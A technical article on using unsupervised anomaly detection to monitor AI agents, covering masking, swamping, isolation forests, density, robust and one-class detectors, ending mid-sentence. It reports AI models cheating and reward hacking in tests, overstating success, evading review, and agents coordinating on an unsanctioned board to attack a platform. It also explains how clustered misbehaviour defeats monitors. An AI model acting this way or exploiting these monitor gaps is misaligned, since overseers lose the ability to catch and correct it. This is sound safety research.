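# Unsupervised anomaly detection as a monitor for AI misbehaviour when misbehaviour is common

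## What anomaly detection assumes, and how common misbehaviour can be

Anomaly detection uses statistics and machine learning to find the items in a dataset that do not fit with the rest. Banks use it to spot stolen cards, and network operators use it to spot intruders. Unsupervised anomaly detection works without labels, such as records of which past transactions were fraudulent. The detector learns what is normal from the data as they are and gives each item an anomaly score, which is higher the less the item resembles that norm. A person or another program then reviews the highest-scoring items.

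Anomaly detection also appeals to people who monitor AI models. Many of these models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by issuing commands to a computer. An agent run is the full record of an agent's work on one task, made up of single actions such as tool calls. Operators want to catch misbehaviour, which here means any output or action that is harmful, deceptive or against the rules of the task, whether or not it is unusual. Most monitors need a description or example of what to look for. A supervised probe, for instance, is a small classifier trained on a model's internal numbers after someone has labelled them safe or unsafe. Anomaly detection needs no labels, so it might catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet.

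Unsupervised anomaly detection assumes that bad items are rare and different from the rest. If so, a detector can learn from the data what normal items look like and flag those that are far from normal. Card fraud fits this assumption fairly well, since thieves are a small minority of card users and tend to buy unusual things. AI misbehaviour fits it less well. Thousands of copies of a model share the same weights, so a habit in one copy is likely to appear in all of them, and a faulty task that can't be solved honestly will push many copies towards the same shortcut.

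The assumption that misbehaviour looks different from normal behaviour can fail too. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe an agent that was assigned to fix a software bug and retrieved the official fix by running git log, a command that lists a project's past changes. They showed this action to a language model and asked whether anything looked suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step", which is understandable, because honest programmers often run the same command. Harmless behaviour can also be unusual, such as a reply in a rare language or an eccentric way of debugging. A high anomaly score shows that behaviour is unusual, so it is evidence of misbehaviour only to the extent that unusual behaviour tends to be misbehaviour.

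### Turning an output into numbers

Detectors compare numbers, so the text must first be converted to numbers. The simplest way is to use a separate model to produce an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Similar texts get similar lists. Zhong and colleagues use lists with 3,072 entries.

Another method uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes or writes a text, which can hold information that the text does not show. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then broke its activations down into about 2.1 million components. One component, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active in all the misaligned models they examined and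 distinguished them from the aligned ones. This method requires access to the model's internals.

Agents' actions need an extra step before embedding. Their raw text is full of file names and project names, so the embedding may reflect which project the agent was working on more than what it was doing. Zhong and colleagues therefore have a language model write a two-line summary of each action and its apparent purpose, without the names, and embed that instead. A typical first line is "Read a range of lines from a source file". The choice of text determines which actions count as different. A detector that works on raw text may flag an unusual project, while one that works on summaries will miss any difference the summaries leave out.

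### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Two quantities describe how common misbehaviour is. Prevalence (π) is the share of misbehaviour among the outputs that the detector evaluates. Contamination (ε) is its share in the reference set, the data from which the detector learns what is normal. A reference set is clean if somebody has checked that it contains no misbehaviour.

A toy example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose each output is a single number. Ordinary outputs scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and misbehaving outputs scatter around 10 with the same spread. The detector takes the mean and standard deviation of its reference set and scores each output by its distance from that mean, in standard deviations. If a share ε of the reference set is misbehaviour, the mean is 10ε and the standard deviation is √(1 + 100ε(1 − ε)). An output at 10 then gets the score

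10(1 − ε) / √(1 + 100ε(1 − ε)),

and an output at 0 gets the same expression with 10ε on top.

| Contamination ε | Score of an output at 10 (misbehaving) | Score of an output at 0 (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1% | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

With a conventional cut-off of 3, the detector catches nearly all misbehaviour at 1% contamination but misses most of it at 10%. This effect is called masking, because the anomalies together shift the detector's estimate of normal and so hide one another. At 60%, the ordinary outputs have the higher scores, so any flags will fall on them first. Flagging normal items because anomalies have distorted the estimate of normal is called swamping. Means and standard deviations are unusually easy to distort, and better detectors tolerate more contamination. But at 50% the data form two groups of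 equal size, and nothing in the data identifies which group is the misbehaviour.

Prevalence does not appear in the formula. Whether common misbehaviour defeats the detector depends on how much of it gets into the reference set, and there are three cases to distinguish.

With a clean reference set, ε is zero. In the toy example, the misbehaving output then scores 10 whether such outputs make up 1% or 90% of the new outputs. But somebody has to check that the reference set is clean, and the set must resemble the new outputs in every harmless respect, or the detector will flag harmless novelty.

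An unlabelled pool is data that the detector both learns from and scores, as when a company runs a detector over last month's agent logs. Here ε equals π, and every row of the table applies unchanged.

An intermediate case is a reference set that contains some misbehaviour, but less than the outputs being judged. For example, runs of an older model might serve as the reference for a newer one. If 2% of the older runs are bad and half of the newer ones are, the toy detector still gives a misbehaving output a score of 5.7. Zhong and colleagues' method relies on this kind of difference, because it looks for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others. They note that the signal weakens when the misbehaviour is equally common in every group.

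### Measuring a detector

The usual summary measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal item. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, as in the last row of the table, where the AUROC is about 0.08. At 10% contamination the AUROC is still close to 1 because the scores are still in the right order, even though the fixed cut-off has failed. A detector can therefore have a good AUROC and still catch nothing at a particular threshold.

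For that reason many experimenters also give the detection rate at 5% false alarms, which is the share of anomalies flagged when the threshold is set to flag 5% of normal items. Neither measure changes with prevalence as long as the reference set stays the same, but a larger share of flags are correct when misbehaviour is more common. For example, suppose a detector with a clean reference set catches 60% of misbehaviour at 5% false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are bad, it flags 60 bad outputs and 495 good ones, so about one flag in nine is correct. If half of them are bad, it flags 3,000 bad outputs and 250 good ones, so 92% of the flags are correct.

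But an operator without labels cannot set the threshold this way, because it requires knowing which items are normal. A common substitute is to review the 5% of all outputs ranked most anomalous. If 40% of outputs are bad, the reviewer will then see only an eighth of the bad ones, even with a perfect ranking.

### How often models misbehave

The best figures come from tests, where evaluators know the rules and can read the runs afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with a defined scope. It counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules and the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested for this attempted to cheat. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (over 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5,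 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the language model that labelled the runs misses some cases. AISI found no clear trend with capability, so there is little reason to expect cheating to become rarer as models improve.

Averages like these can hide much higher rates on particular tasks. When the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. METR published no percentage, but the effect on its results gives an idea of the scale. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. On several of the longer tasks, every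 usable attempt involved an attempt to cheat, so METR had no data left when it discarded those attempts.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects further cases of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Claude Opus 4.6 tried it in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a task set called MirrorCode. The software company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a coding benchmark, and the auditor judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful fixes. Rogero also reprints a table, published by METR in June 2025, of reward-hacking rates under different wordings of the prompt. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and also 80% with "Please do not cheat" added. It was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only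 methods the task's designer likely intended. The lowest rate in the table is 70%.

These are tests, and several of them are hard or faulty in ways that invite cheating. Misbehaviour looks milder in ordinary use. Rogero cites an audit of real coding sessions in which nearly 2% contained flagrant or highly consequential cases of overstating success or evading review, and lesser cases were much more frequent. ε may well be near the top of the toy table for a month of pooled ordinary sessions, but it may be at the bottom for pooled runs on one badly built benchmark.

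### What one counts

How common misbehaviour is can also depend heavily on which agents are counted. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the participants were at most a few per cent of the total. But they were more than half of the roughly 1,200 agents that had been in contact through an unsanctioned message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. A detector trained on those 533 agents would have treated joining the attack as normal.

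A monitor usually assesses either whole runs or individual actions. In August 2026 AISI disclosed tests run under deliberately permissive conditions. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports 19 out-of-scope actions in these tests, spread across 10 of 122 runs (8%). The share of actions that were out of scope must be far smaller, because runs are long. In *SWE-chat*, a public collection of real coding sessions, 6,000 sessions contain 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 each. If 80% of runs of that length contained one cheating action each, only 1.4% of actions would be cheating.

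ImpossibleBench sets coding tasks that have no honest solution, so every run that passes has cheated. Zhong and colleagues searched 26,375 actions by GPT-5 on these tasks with a strict rule that counted only the first edit to a test file. The rule matched 297 actions, or 1.1%. The true share is higher because the rule ignores other ways of cheating, but cheating may still be a small minority of the actions. But on another benchmark, Commit0, a similar rule matched 17.3% of the actions by MiniMax-M2.5.

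Scoring actions instead of runs therefore often makes misbehaviour rare enough for anomaly detection, but also less likely to stand out. A single git log command looks innocent. The copied fix several steps later shows that it wasn't, but a detector that scores one action at a time never connects the two. Rare actions can also resemble one another. Zhong and colleagues note that the actions they sought stood out against other groups of runs but could form dense clusters within their own group. An action with a hundred near-copies may get a low anomaly score even if together they make up only 1% of the data.

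## How isolation, density and one-class detectors work

Whether near-copies make one another look normal depends on how the detector measures unusualness, which differs between the common methods. In the example used here to compare them, a company runs a detector over 1,000 unlabelled answers from its customer-service chatbot. In the 1% pool, 10 answers misbehave by inventing a refund policy. In the 30% pool, 300 do, and their embeddings lie close together because they all invent much the same policy. In both pools, the detector learns from the same answers it scores, so contamination equals prevalence.

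According to *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, detectors that rely on rarity normally do well when anomalies make up 1–10% of the data. They may fail when the share passes 30%, as it can when an attacker floods a network with requests. The reasons for failure and the possible repairs differ from method to method.

### Isolation forest

An isolation forest scores an item by the number of random cuts needed to separate it from the others. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, review a large family of such methods. The original one works like this:

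1. Draw a random sample from the pool, usually of 256 answers.
2. Pick one entry of the embedding at random, then pick a random cut-off between the smallest and largest values of that entry in the sample. Answers below the cut-off go one way and the rest go the other way.
3. Cut each part again in the same manner until every answer is alone. The sequence of cuts forms a tree.
4. Count the cuts between the start and a given answer x. This count is the path length, h(x).
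5. Build about 100 such trees from fresh samples and take the average path length, E[h(x)].

The anomaly score is then

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n.

Here n is the sample size, and H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, which is close to ln(i) + 0.577. The quantity c(n) is the average path length in a random tree with n items, so an answer whose path length equals c(n) scores exactly 0.5. For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.25, so a path length of 5 gives a score of about 0.71 and one of 12 gives about 0.44.

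Outliers have short paths because each cut-off is uniformly random over the whole range, so many of the cuts fall in the wide empty gaps beside them. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact expected path length for data on a line. For sorted values x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, the expected path length of xᵢ is a sum with one term for each gap between neighbouring values. Each term is the gap's width divided by the distance from xᵢ to the gap's far end.

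A small example shows masking with this formula. Five ordinary answers lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one misbehaving answer lies at 14. The misbehaving answer stands out because its expected path length is 1.3, while the shortest among the ordinary answers is 2.8. If three near-copies at 13.8, 13.9 and 14 replace it, the middle one has an expected path length of 3.3, because the tree still has to separate it from the other two after cutting across the gap. The ordinary answer at 0 still has an expected path length of 2.8, so it now looks more anomalous than the middle misbehaving answer.

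An isolation forest can still detect a cluster of near-copies if the cluster is far enough from the rest of the data. Zheng and colleagues prove that the gap needed to detect every member of a cluster at the edge of the data grows with the square of the cluster's size, if the spacing of the data is otherwise similar, so twice as many near-copies need a gap four times as wide. The theorem covers only clusters that are small relative to the ordinary data, so it does not strictly apply to the 30% pool, but it suggests that a larger pool would also need a wider gap.

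Sampling is the method's main defence. A sample of 256 from the 1% pool contains two or three refund answers on average. If we generously assume that a single cut separates them from everything else, one or two more cuts isolate one of them, for a path length of 2 to 3 and a score above 0.8. A sample from the 30% pool contains about 77 refund answers. After the same first cut, isolating one of them takes a further c(77), or about 7.8 cuts, and the score drops to 0.55. A typical ordinary answer scores 0.49, so typical refund answers still rank slightly higher. But if the ordinary answers are evenly spaced on a line, the one at the far edge has a path length of about 7 and a score of 0.63, which puts it ahead of a typical refund answer. A reviewer working down the list would see many harmless but unusual answers before most of the invented policies.

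Smaller samples help somewhat. With 16 answers per tree, about five come from the refund cluster, and under the same assumption the typical scores separate to roughly 0.59 and 0.48. Sampling reduces the number of near-copies in each tree but leaves their share at 30%, so it delays masking but cannot remove it. Once refund answers exceed half of the pool, ordinary answers are the smaller group in a typical sample and tend to get the shorter paths.

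Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder (2019), in *PIDForest*, tested a similar case. They drew 970 points at random from the corners of a ten-dimensional cube and placed 30 identical anomalies at its centre. The isolation forest detected the anomalies when each tree used a small sample but stopped detecting them as the samples grew. Only 3% of the points were anomalous, so near-duplicates can be missed even when they make up far less than 30% of the data. *RIFT* (2026) reports the same pattern for a detector that links points into trees by distance. Tight clusters of anomalies resembled a dense normal region until small random samples broke them up.

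Gopalan and colleagues' own detector found the 30 copies at every sample size they tried. It scores a point by the emptiest box around it, where emptiness is the box's volume divided by the number of points inside, so it does not need to separate identical copies from one another. But more copies still lower the score. A box that covers half of the space and holds 30 copies has an emptiness of 1/60, compared with an average of 1/1,000 for the whole pool. With 300 copies, its emptiness falls to 1/600, and a few ordinary answers in a sparse region can easily score higher.

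A large cluster of misbehaviour can also make other misbehaviour harder to detect. With 300 refund answers, the pool has two dense groups with a gap between them. Zheng and colleagues found that isolation forests are less sensitive to single anomalies in such a gap than to ones at the outer edge. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022) show a related fault in *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*. Each cut uses only one coordinate, so an empty region gets too low an anomaly score if it shares one coordinate range with one group and another range with the other group. A new kind of misbehaviour, such as an answer that leaks a customer's address, could land in one of these regions. Xu and colleagues reduce the fault by passing the data through untrained neural networks with random weights before cutting, which changes the regions' shapes.

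### Density methods

Density methods estimate how crowded the space is around each answer and treat sparse regions as anomalous. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, state the difficulty in a form that covers all of them. The detector ought to learn the density of ordinary answers, p₊(x). What the pool actually provides is a mixture,

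p(x) = (1 − ε)p₊(x) + εp₋(x),

where p₋ is the density of misbehaving answers. If misbehaviour is rare or spread thinly over the whole space, the second term hardly matters. Ruff and colleagues point out that some well-known detectors implicitly assume exactly that: anomalies are equally likely anywhere and have no clusters of their own. The 300 refund answers violate this assumption about as badly as they could.

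Kernel density estimation is the most direct way to estimate p(x). It puts a small bump, usually a bell curve, on every answer in the pool and adds up the bumps. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the total, so it is high where answers are sparse. In the earlier toy example, ordinary answers lie around 0 on a number line and misbehaving ones around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. When 1% of the pool is misbehaving, the density at 10 is about a hundredth of the density at 0. Only two or three of the 990 ordinary answers lie in sparser places, more than 3 standard deviations from 0.

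In the 30% pool, the density at 10 is three sevenths of the density at 0. About 135 of the 700 ordinary answers lie more than 1.3 standard deviations from 0, and all of them look more anomalous than a refund answer at 10. The problem is worse if the refund answers resemble one another more than the ordinary answers do. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the density at 10 is 43% higher than at 0, so an invented refund policy looks like the most normal answer in the pool.

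Embeddings create a separate problem because they have so many dimensions. Ruff and colleagues note that the number of samples a kernel density estimate needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A thousand answers are far too few for an embedding with 3,072 entries, so practitioners usually compress the data first, typically with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. If the pool contains only ten refund answers, they add little variation, and compression may discard the direction that distinguishes them. The 300 in the 30% pool add a great deal, so the difference between the two groups probably survives compression, but the density score still treats both groups as normal.

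A Gaussian mixture model describes the pool as a handful of bell-shaped clouds:

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K).

Each cloud has a centre μ, a shape Σ and a weight w, the share of the data it accounts for. Fitting starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that each answer belongs to each cloud, and the second moves and reshapes the clouds to suit those probabilities. In the 1% pool, a model with few clouds will usually fit them to larger groups of ordinary answers and leave the refund answers in a sparse region. In the 30% pool, one cloud will almost certainly settle on the refund answers with a weight near 0.3, so they will get unremarkable scores even though the model has separated them from the other answers. Somebody who read three answers from each cloud would spot the refund policy at once, but this is a small amount of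 labelling.

The local outlier factor compares the density around an answer with the density around its k nearest neighbours, so that a sparse but harmless group doesn't count as anomalous just for being sparse. The method treats the distance from an answer x to a neighbour o as at least the distance from o to o's own kth nearest neighbour, which smooths out chance differences. The local density of x is 1 divided by the average of these distances over its k neighbours. The local outlier factor is the average local density of the neighbours divided by the local density of x. A value near 1 means that x is about as crowded as its surroundings, and a value well above 1 marks an outlier.

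The factor depends heavily on k, the number of neighbours. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, a MathWorks guide for users of its statistics software, sets k to 500 for a dataset of 24,075 observations, and the same ratio gives about 20 here. In the 1% pool, there are only 9 other refund answers, so at least 11 of a refund answer's 20 neighbours are ordinary answers from a distant, denser region. If those 11 are ten times as dense as the refund answer, and the other 9 are refund answers as sparse as it is, the factor is (9 × 1 + 11 × 10)/20, or about 6. In the 30% pool, all 20 neighbours are refund answers with the same density, so the factor is about 1, however far they are from the rest of the pool.

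Raising k above 300 would bring ordinary answers back into the comparison. It would also put every harmless group with fewer than k members at risk of being flagged, such as 40 answers in Portuguese or 100 about broken screens, which is a form of swamping. k also has an upper limit, because above 700 the ordinary answers start to have refund answers among their k nearest neighbours. Zheng and colleagues analyse a simpler detector that uses the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, and their guarantee for clusters requires k to be much larger than the cluster and much smaller than the ordinary group. That leaves a wide range for k when the cluster has 10 answers and the ordinary group has 990, but almost none when they have 300 and 700. If the two groups are the same size, no k is larger than one and smaller than the other.

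This weakness has been known since at least 2009, when Ting, Tan and Liu argued in *Mass* that neither distance nor density can rank clustered anomalies accurately, so they proposed a different measure.

### Distance from the mean, and a robust repair

The Mahalanobis distance is the many-dimensional version of counting standard deviations from the mean. If m is the mean of the pool and S is its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, then

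d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)).

Dividing by S makes the same difference count for less in directions where answers vary widely than in directions where they hardly vary. Ranking answers by this distance is equivalent to fitting a single Gaussian distribution to the pool.

In one dimension, this is the toy detector from before. A refund answer lies about 7 standard deviations from the mean in the 1% pool but only 1.5 in the 30% pool, where the mean has moved to 3 and the standard deviation has grown to about 4.7. A common cut-off for a single coordinate is 2.24, which flags 2.5% of purely Gaussian data. Almost all of the misbehaviour in the 30% pool scores below that. The ranking is still mostly right, because an answer at 0 scores only 0.6.

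Statisticians have worked on this kind of masking for decades, and their best-known remedy is the minimum covariance determinant. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) illustrates it with chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. Seven wines clearly stood out under the method's robust estimates, but none did under the ordinary mean and covariance.

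The idea is to compute the mean and covariance from a subset of h items that lie close together, and to ignore the rest. Out of all subsets of size h, where h is at least half of the pool, the method takes the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the volume of the cloud, so this is the most compact subset. Trying all subsets is impossible for a pool of any size, so the standard algorithm improves on random guesses:

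1. Start from a few random answers and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Compute the distance of every answer in the pool from that mean.
3. Keep the h closest answers and recompute the mean and covariance from these. The determinant can only fall or stay the same.
4. Repeat until it stops falling. Do the whole thing from many random starts and keep the best result.

Discarding half of the good data makes the estimates noisy, so a final pass normally adds back the answers within the cut-off and recomputes the estimates.

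On the number line, with h = 500, the most compact subset of the 30% pool contains only ordinary answers, and after the final pass a refund answer is again close to 10 standard deviations from the centre. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) recommends setting h to three quarters of the data for most uses, because the method then withstands up to 25% outliers and wastes less good data. In the 30% pool, however, any 750 answers must include at least 50 refund answers, and the 25% guarantee no longer holds. Setting h to about half the data, the most cautious choice, raises the limit to 50%. No method of this type can go higher, because beyond that point the misbehaving answers could be the compact majority.

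The guarantee also promises less than it appears to. The technical term is breakdown value: the smallest share of the data that, replaced with arbitrary values, can push the estimate beyond all bounds. Below this share the error has a limit, but the limit may be large, and tight clusters in many dimensions exploit this. Suppose that a subset contains a share q of virtually identical answers at distance D from the ordinary mean, and that the rest of it is a random draw of ordinary answers. With p coordinates, the determinant of its covariance matrix is

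(1 − q)^p × (1 + qD²)

times that of the ordinary answers. The identical answers have no spread of their own, so they shrink the cloud in every one of the p directions, while their distance stretches it in only one.

For the 30% pool with h near 500, q can reach 0.6. With D = 10 and a single coordinate, the expression equals about 24, and the algorithm excludes the refund answers. With ten coordinates it equals 0.006, compared with about 0.08 for the 500 most central ordinary answers if they follow a Gaussian distribution. The most compact subset now includes all the refund answers, which therefore have the lowest distances in the pool. Nearly identical answers can thus defeat the robust method at 30%, well below its nominal limit. The method would still work if the refund answers varied as much as ordinary ones do.

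The ordinary Mahalanobis distance also fails in this setting. With ten coordinates, a refund answer in the 30% pool still scores 1.5, but a typical ordinary answer now scores about 3.6 because it can differ from the mean in all ten. The ordinary answer therefore ranks as more anomalous than the refund answer, the reverse of their order on the number line.

Sample size also limits the number of dimensions these methods can use. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five items per dimension, so a pool of 1,000 answers supports fewer than 200 dimensions. A raw embedding with 3,072 dimensions would need more than 15,000 answers. They also describe a regularised variant for data with more dimensions than items, which stabilises the covariance matrix by mixing in a simple fixed matrix.

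### One-class methods

One-class methods draw a boundary around the normal region without estimating density. *Multi-Perspective Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes the two classic versions. A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) uses a flat boundary to separate most of the data from the origin. Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses most of the data in a sphere.

The one-class SVM first transforms each answer x into a new set of coordinates, φ(x), then looks for a direction w and an offset ρ that minimise

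½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Each ξᵢ is the amount by which answer i falls on the wrong side, and it is zero for answers on the right side. SVDD has a similar objective. It looks for a centre c and a radius R that minimise

R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, controls how many answers end up outside. In the SVDD objective, reducing R² by a tiny amount lowers the first term by that amount and raises the second by that amount multiplied by the number of answers outside and divided by νn. Shrinking the sphere therefore lowers the objective until about νn answers are outside. The one-class SVM behaves in the same way, with ρ in the role of the radius. With ν = 0.05 and 1,000 answers, about 50 end up outside, whatever the answers contain.

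This can work well in the 1% pool, because the 50 places outside the sphere have room for all 10 refund answers and 40 unusual ordinary ones. In the 30% pool, at least 250 of the 300 refund answers must fall inside the sphere. Ruff and colleagues observe that the objective treats every unlabelled item as if it were labelled normal, with ν as the only allowance for error.

It seems natural to fix this by setting ν to 0.3, but with a plain sphere that isn't enough. Imagine two tight groups at a distance D from each other, with a share ε of the pool in the misbehaving one. Place the centre somewhere between them, at a distance a from the ordinary group, and let the sphere just reach that group, so that R = a. If the misbehaving group is outside, the objective equals

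a² + (ε/ν)((D − a)² − a²),

which is smallest at a = Dε/ν. The misbehaving group lies outside this sphere only if a is less than D/2, and so only if ν is greater than 2ε. At 30% contamination, ν would have to exceed 60%. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a large distant group pulls the centre towards itself, and stretching the sphere over both groups is cheaper than leaving one out. At 1% contamination, any ν above 2% will do.

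Most users apply a kernel rather than fit a plain sphere. A kernel is a function that compares pairs of answers and implicitly gives them new coordinates. With the common Gaussian kernel, the one-class SVM and SVDD become equivalent, and their boundary can curve or split into several separate regions. This helps when ordinary answers fall into separate topics. But the 300 refund answers are also numerous and similar enough to get a region of their own. With ν = 0.3, the 300 answers left outside the boundary will mostly be scattered ordinary ones.

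Deep SVDD replaces the fixed transformation with a neural network. The network turns each answer into a point φ(x; W), where W stands for the network's weights, and training adjusts the weights to minimise the average squared distance to a fixed centre c:

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖².

The last term discourages large weights. After training, an answer's anomaly score is its squared distance from c. The network is meant to learn the features that ordinary answers share and map those answers close to c. An unfamiliar answer lacks these features, so it should land further away.

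A network can achieve this objective perfectly by mapping every input to c, but then every anomaly score is zero and the detector is useless. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, they usually choose c before training, away from the point that a network with zero weights would output. They also remove the constant offsets (bias terms) from the network's layers, since these would let it output c regardless of the input, and avoid activation functions that level off at a fixed value, because a saturated unit can act as a constant offset.

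Contamination can cause a partial version of the same failure. The refund answers contribute only about 1% of the terms in the objective in the 1% pool, so training may stop before the network learns to map them close to c. In the 30% pool they contribute 30% of the terms, and training pulls them in along with the ordinary answers. A kernel method preserves whatever separation its chosen kernel gives the two groups, even if it fails to flag the right one. Deep SVDD can remove that separation during training, and changing the threshold afterwards can't restore it.

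### Where the threshold goes

All of these methods can produce an anomaly score, and someone must choose the score above which an observation is flagged. In MathWorks' software, the user specifies what fraction of the data is anomalous, and the program sets the threshold to flag that fraction. The guide's worked example assumes 5%, and four detectors, including isolation forest and one-class SVM, each flag about 5% of the same 24,075 observations. They do so because the user chose that fraction, regardless of how many anomalies the data contain.

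The share of the pool that a detector is set to flag limits how much misbehaviour it can catch, however well it ranks the answers. If it flags a share f of a pool with prevalence π, and f is smaller than π, it can catch at most f/π of the misbehaviour. In a pool of 1,000 answers where 30% are misbehaving refund answers, flagging 5% catches at most 50 of the 300, or one sixth. When only 1% are refund answers, the same setting can catch all 10, but it also produces at least 40 false alarms.

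Raising f to 30% removes the ceiling, but the operator would first have to know that prevalence is about 30%, and would then have 300 flags to review. The detector also has to rank misbehaving answers above ordinary ones. In the kernel density example, where the refund answers are tightly clustered, a 30% flag rate mostly adds flags on ordinary answers.

A threshold learned from a separate reference set has no such ceiling, because the number of flags can rise with the amount of misbehaviour. Suppose the company has a clean set of past answers and puts the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. If the ordinary answers in the 30% pool resemble the clean ones, the detector will flag about 35 of the 700, and it can also flag all 300 refund answers. MathWorks' default is to set the threshold at the highest score in the reference set, which produces fewer flags. In the guide's example,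 an isolation forest trained on half of the data then flags only one of the 12,037 remaining observations. With this default, one invented refund policy in the supposedly clean set can raise the threshold to its own score, and later copies of it will pass without a flag.

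## Theory: what can be learned without labels

The refund example showed particular detectors failing when 30% of the pool misbehaved. Theory asks a broader question, namely how much any method could learn from unlabelled outputs, however many of them it had. Let p₀(x) be the density of normal outputs and p₁(x) the density of misbehaviour. With prevalence π, the outputs as a whole have the density

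q(x) = (1 − π)p₀(x) + πp₁(x).

Ruff and colleagues use this same mixture with different symbols. Unlimited data would reveal q exactly but not how to divide it, because many combinations of π, p₀ and p₁ produce the same q. A detector needs further information, though often only a little, to choose between them.

### Reversal far below one half

Suppose each output is a single number. Normal outputs follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 3. Misbehaving outputs are more tightly clustered, as near-copies would be, and follow a bell curve around 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Assume also, generously, that a density detector learns q perfectly from the pool.

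A bell curve's peak height is about 0.4 divided by its standard deviation, which gives 0.133 for normal outputs and 0.798 for misbehaviour. The pool's density is therefore 0.133(1 − π) at 0 and 0.798π + 0.004(1 − π) at 8, where the second term is the tail of the normal outputs. These densities are equal at a prevalence of about 14%. Above that, the detector scores the most typical misbehaving output as more normal than the most typical normal one.

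The detector gets worse well before this point. At 1% prevalence, only about 3% of normal outputs lie in sparser regions than a misbehaving output at 8. That share rises to 14% at 5% prevalence and 39% at 10%. By 30%, the AUROC is only about 0.1, so a reviewer would find misbehaviour much faster by starting from the bottom of the detector's list. But the reviewer couldn't tell from the scores that the ranking had reversed.

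The tipping point depends on how tight the misbehaviour is and on the number of dimensions. If the two groups are well separated and have standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁ in each of d dimensions, the centre of the misbehaviour becomes the denser one when

π/(1 − π) > (σ₁/σ₀)^d.

With the same sixfold difference in spread, the tipping point falls from 14% in one dimension to 2.7% in two and 0.5% in three. Real detectors have limited data and smooth the density, which flattens narrow peaks and raises the tipping point back up. Even so, a density detector can still fail when most outputs are normal.

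### Why robust methods stop at one half

Robust estimates offer more protection, and in one dimension they can be very simple. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) divides each item's distance from the median by the median absolute deviation, and uses a cut-off of 2.5. The median absolute deviation is the median of those distances, multiplied by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation of a bell curve. In the paper's example, five length measurements are about 6.3, but one is mistakenly recorded as 63.1. The bad value scores 1,277.5, compared with only 1.79 using the ordinary mean and standard deviation.

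On the two bell curves, the same score still ranks outputs mostly correctly at 30% prevalence, where the density detector's ranking has reversed. The median of the pool is 1.7 and the scaled deviation is 5.5, so an output at 8 scores 1.1, which is higher than about 93% of normal outputs. However, the cut-off of 2.5 would still catch none of the misbehaviour. At 60% prevalence, the detector treats normal outputs as anomalous and misbehaviour as normal, because the median has moved to 7.5 and the deviation has shrunk to 1.4. An output at 0 now scores 5.3 and an output at 8 scores 0.3.

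Better statistics cannot move this limit. The breakdown point (another name for the breakdown value) is at most one half for any estimate of a centre that shifts by c whenever all the data shift by c. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, derive this from a symmetry argument, which they illustrate with six numbers:

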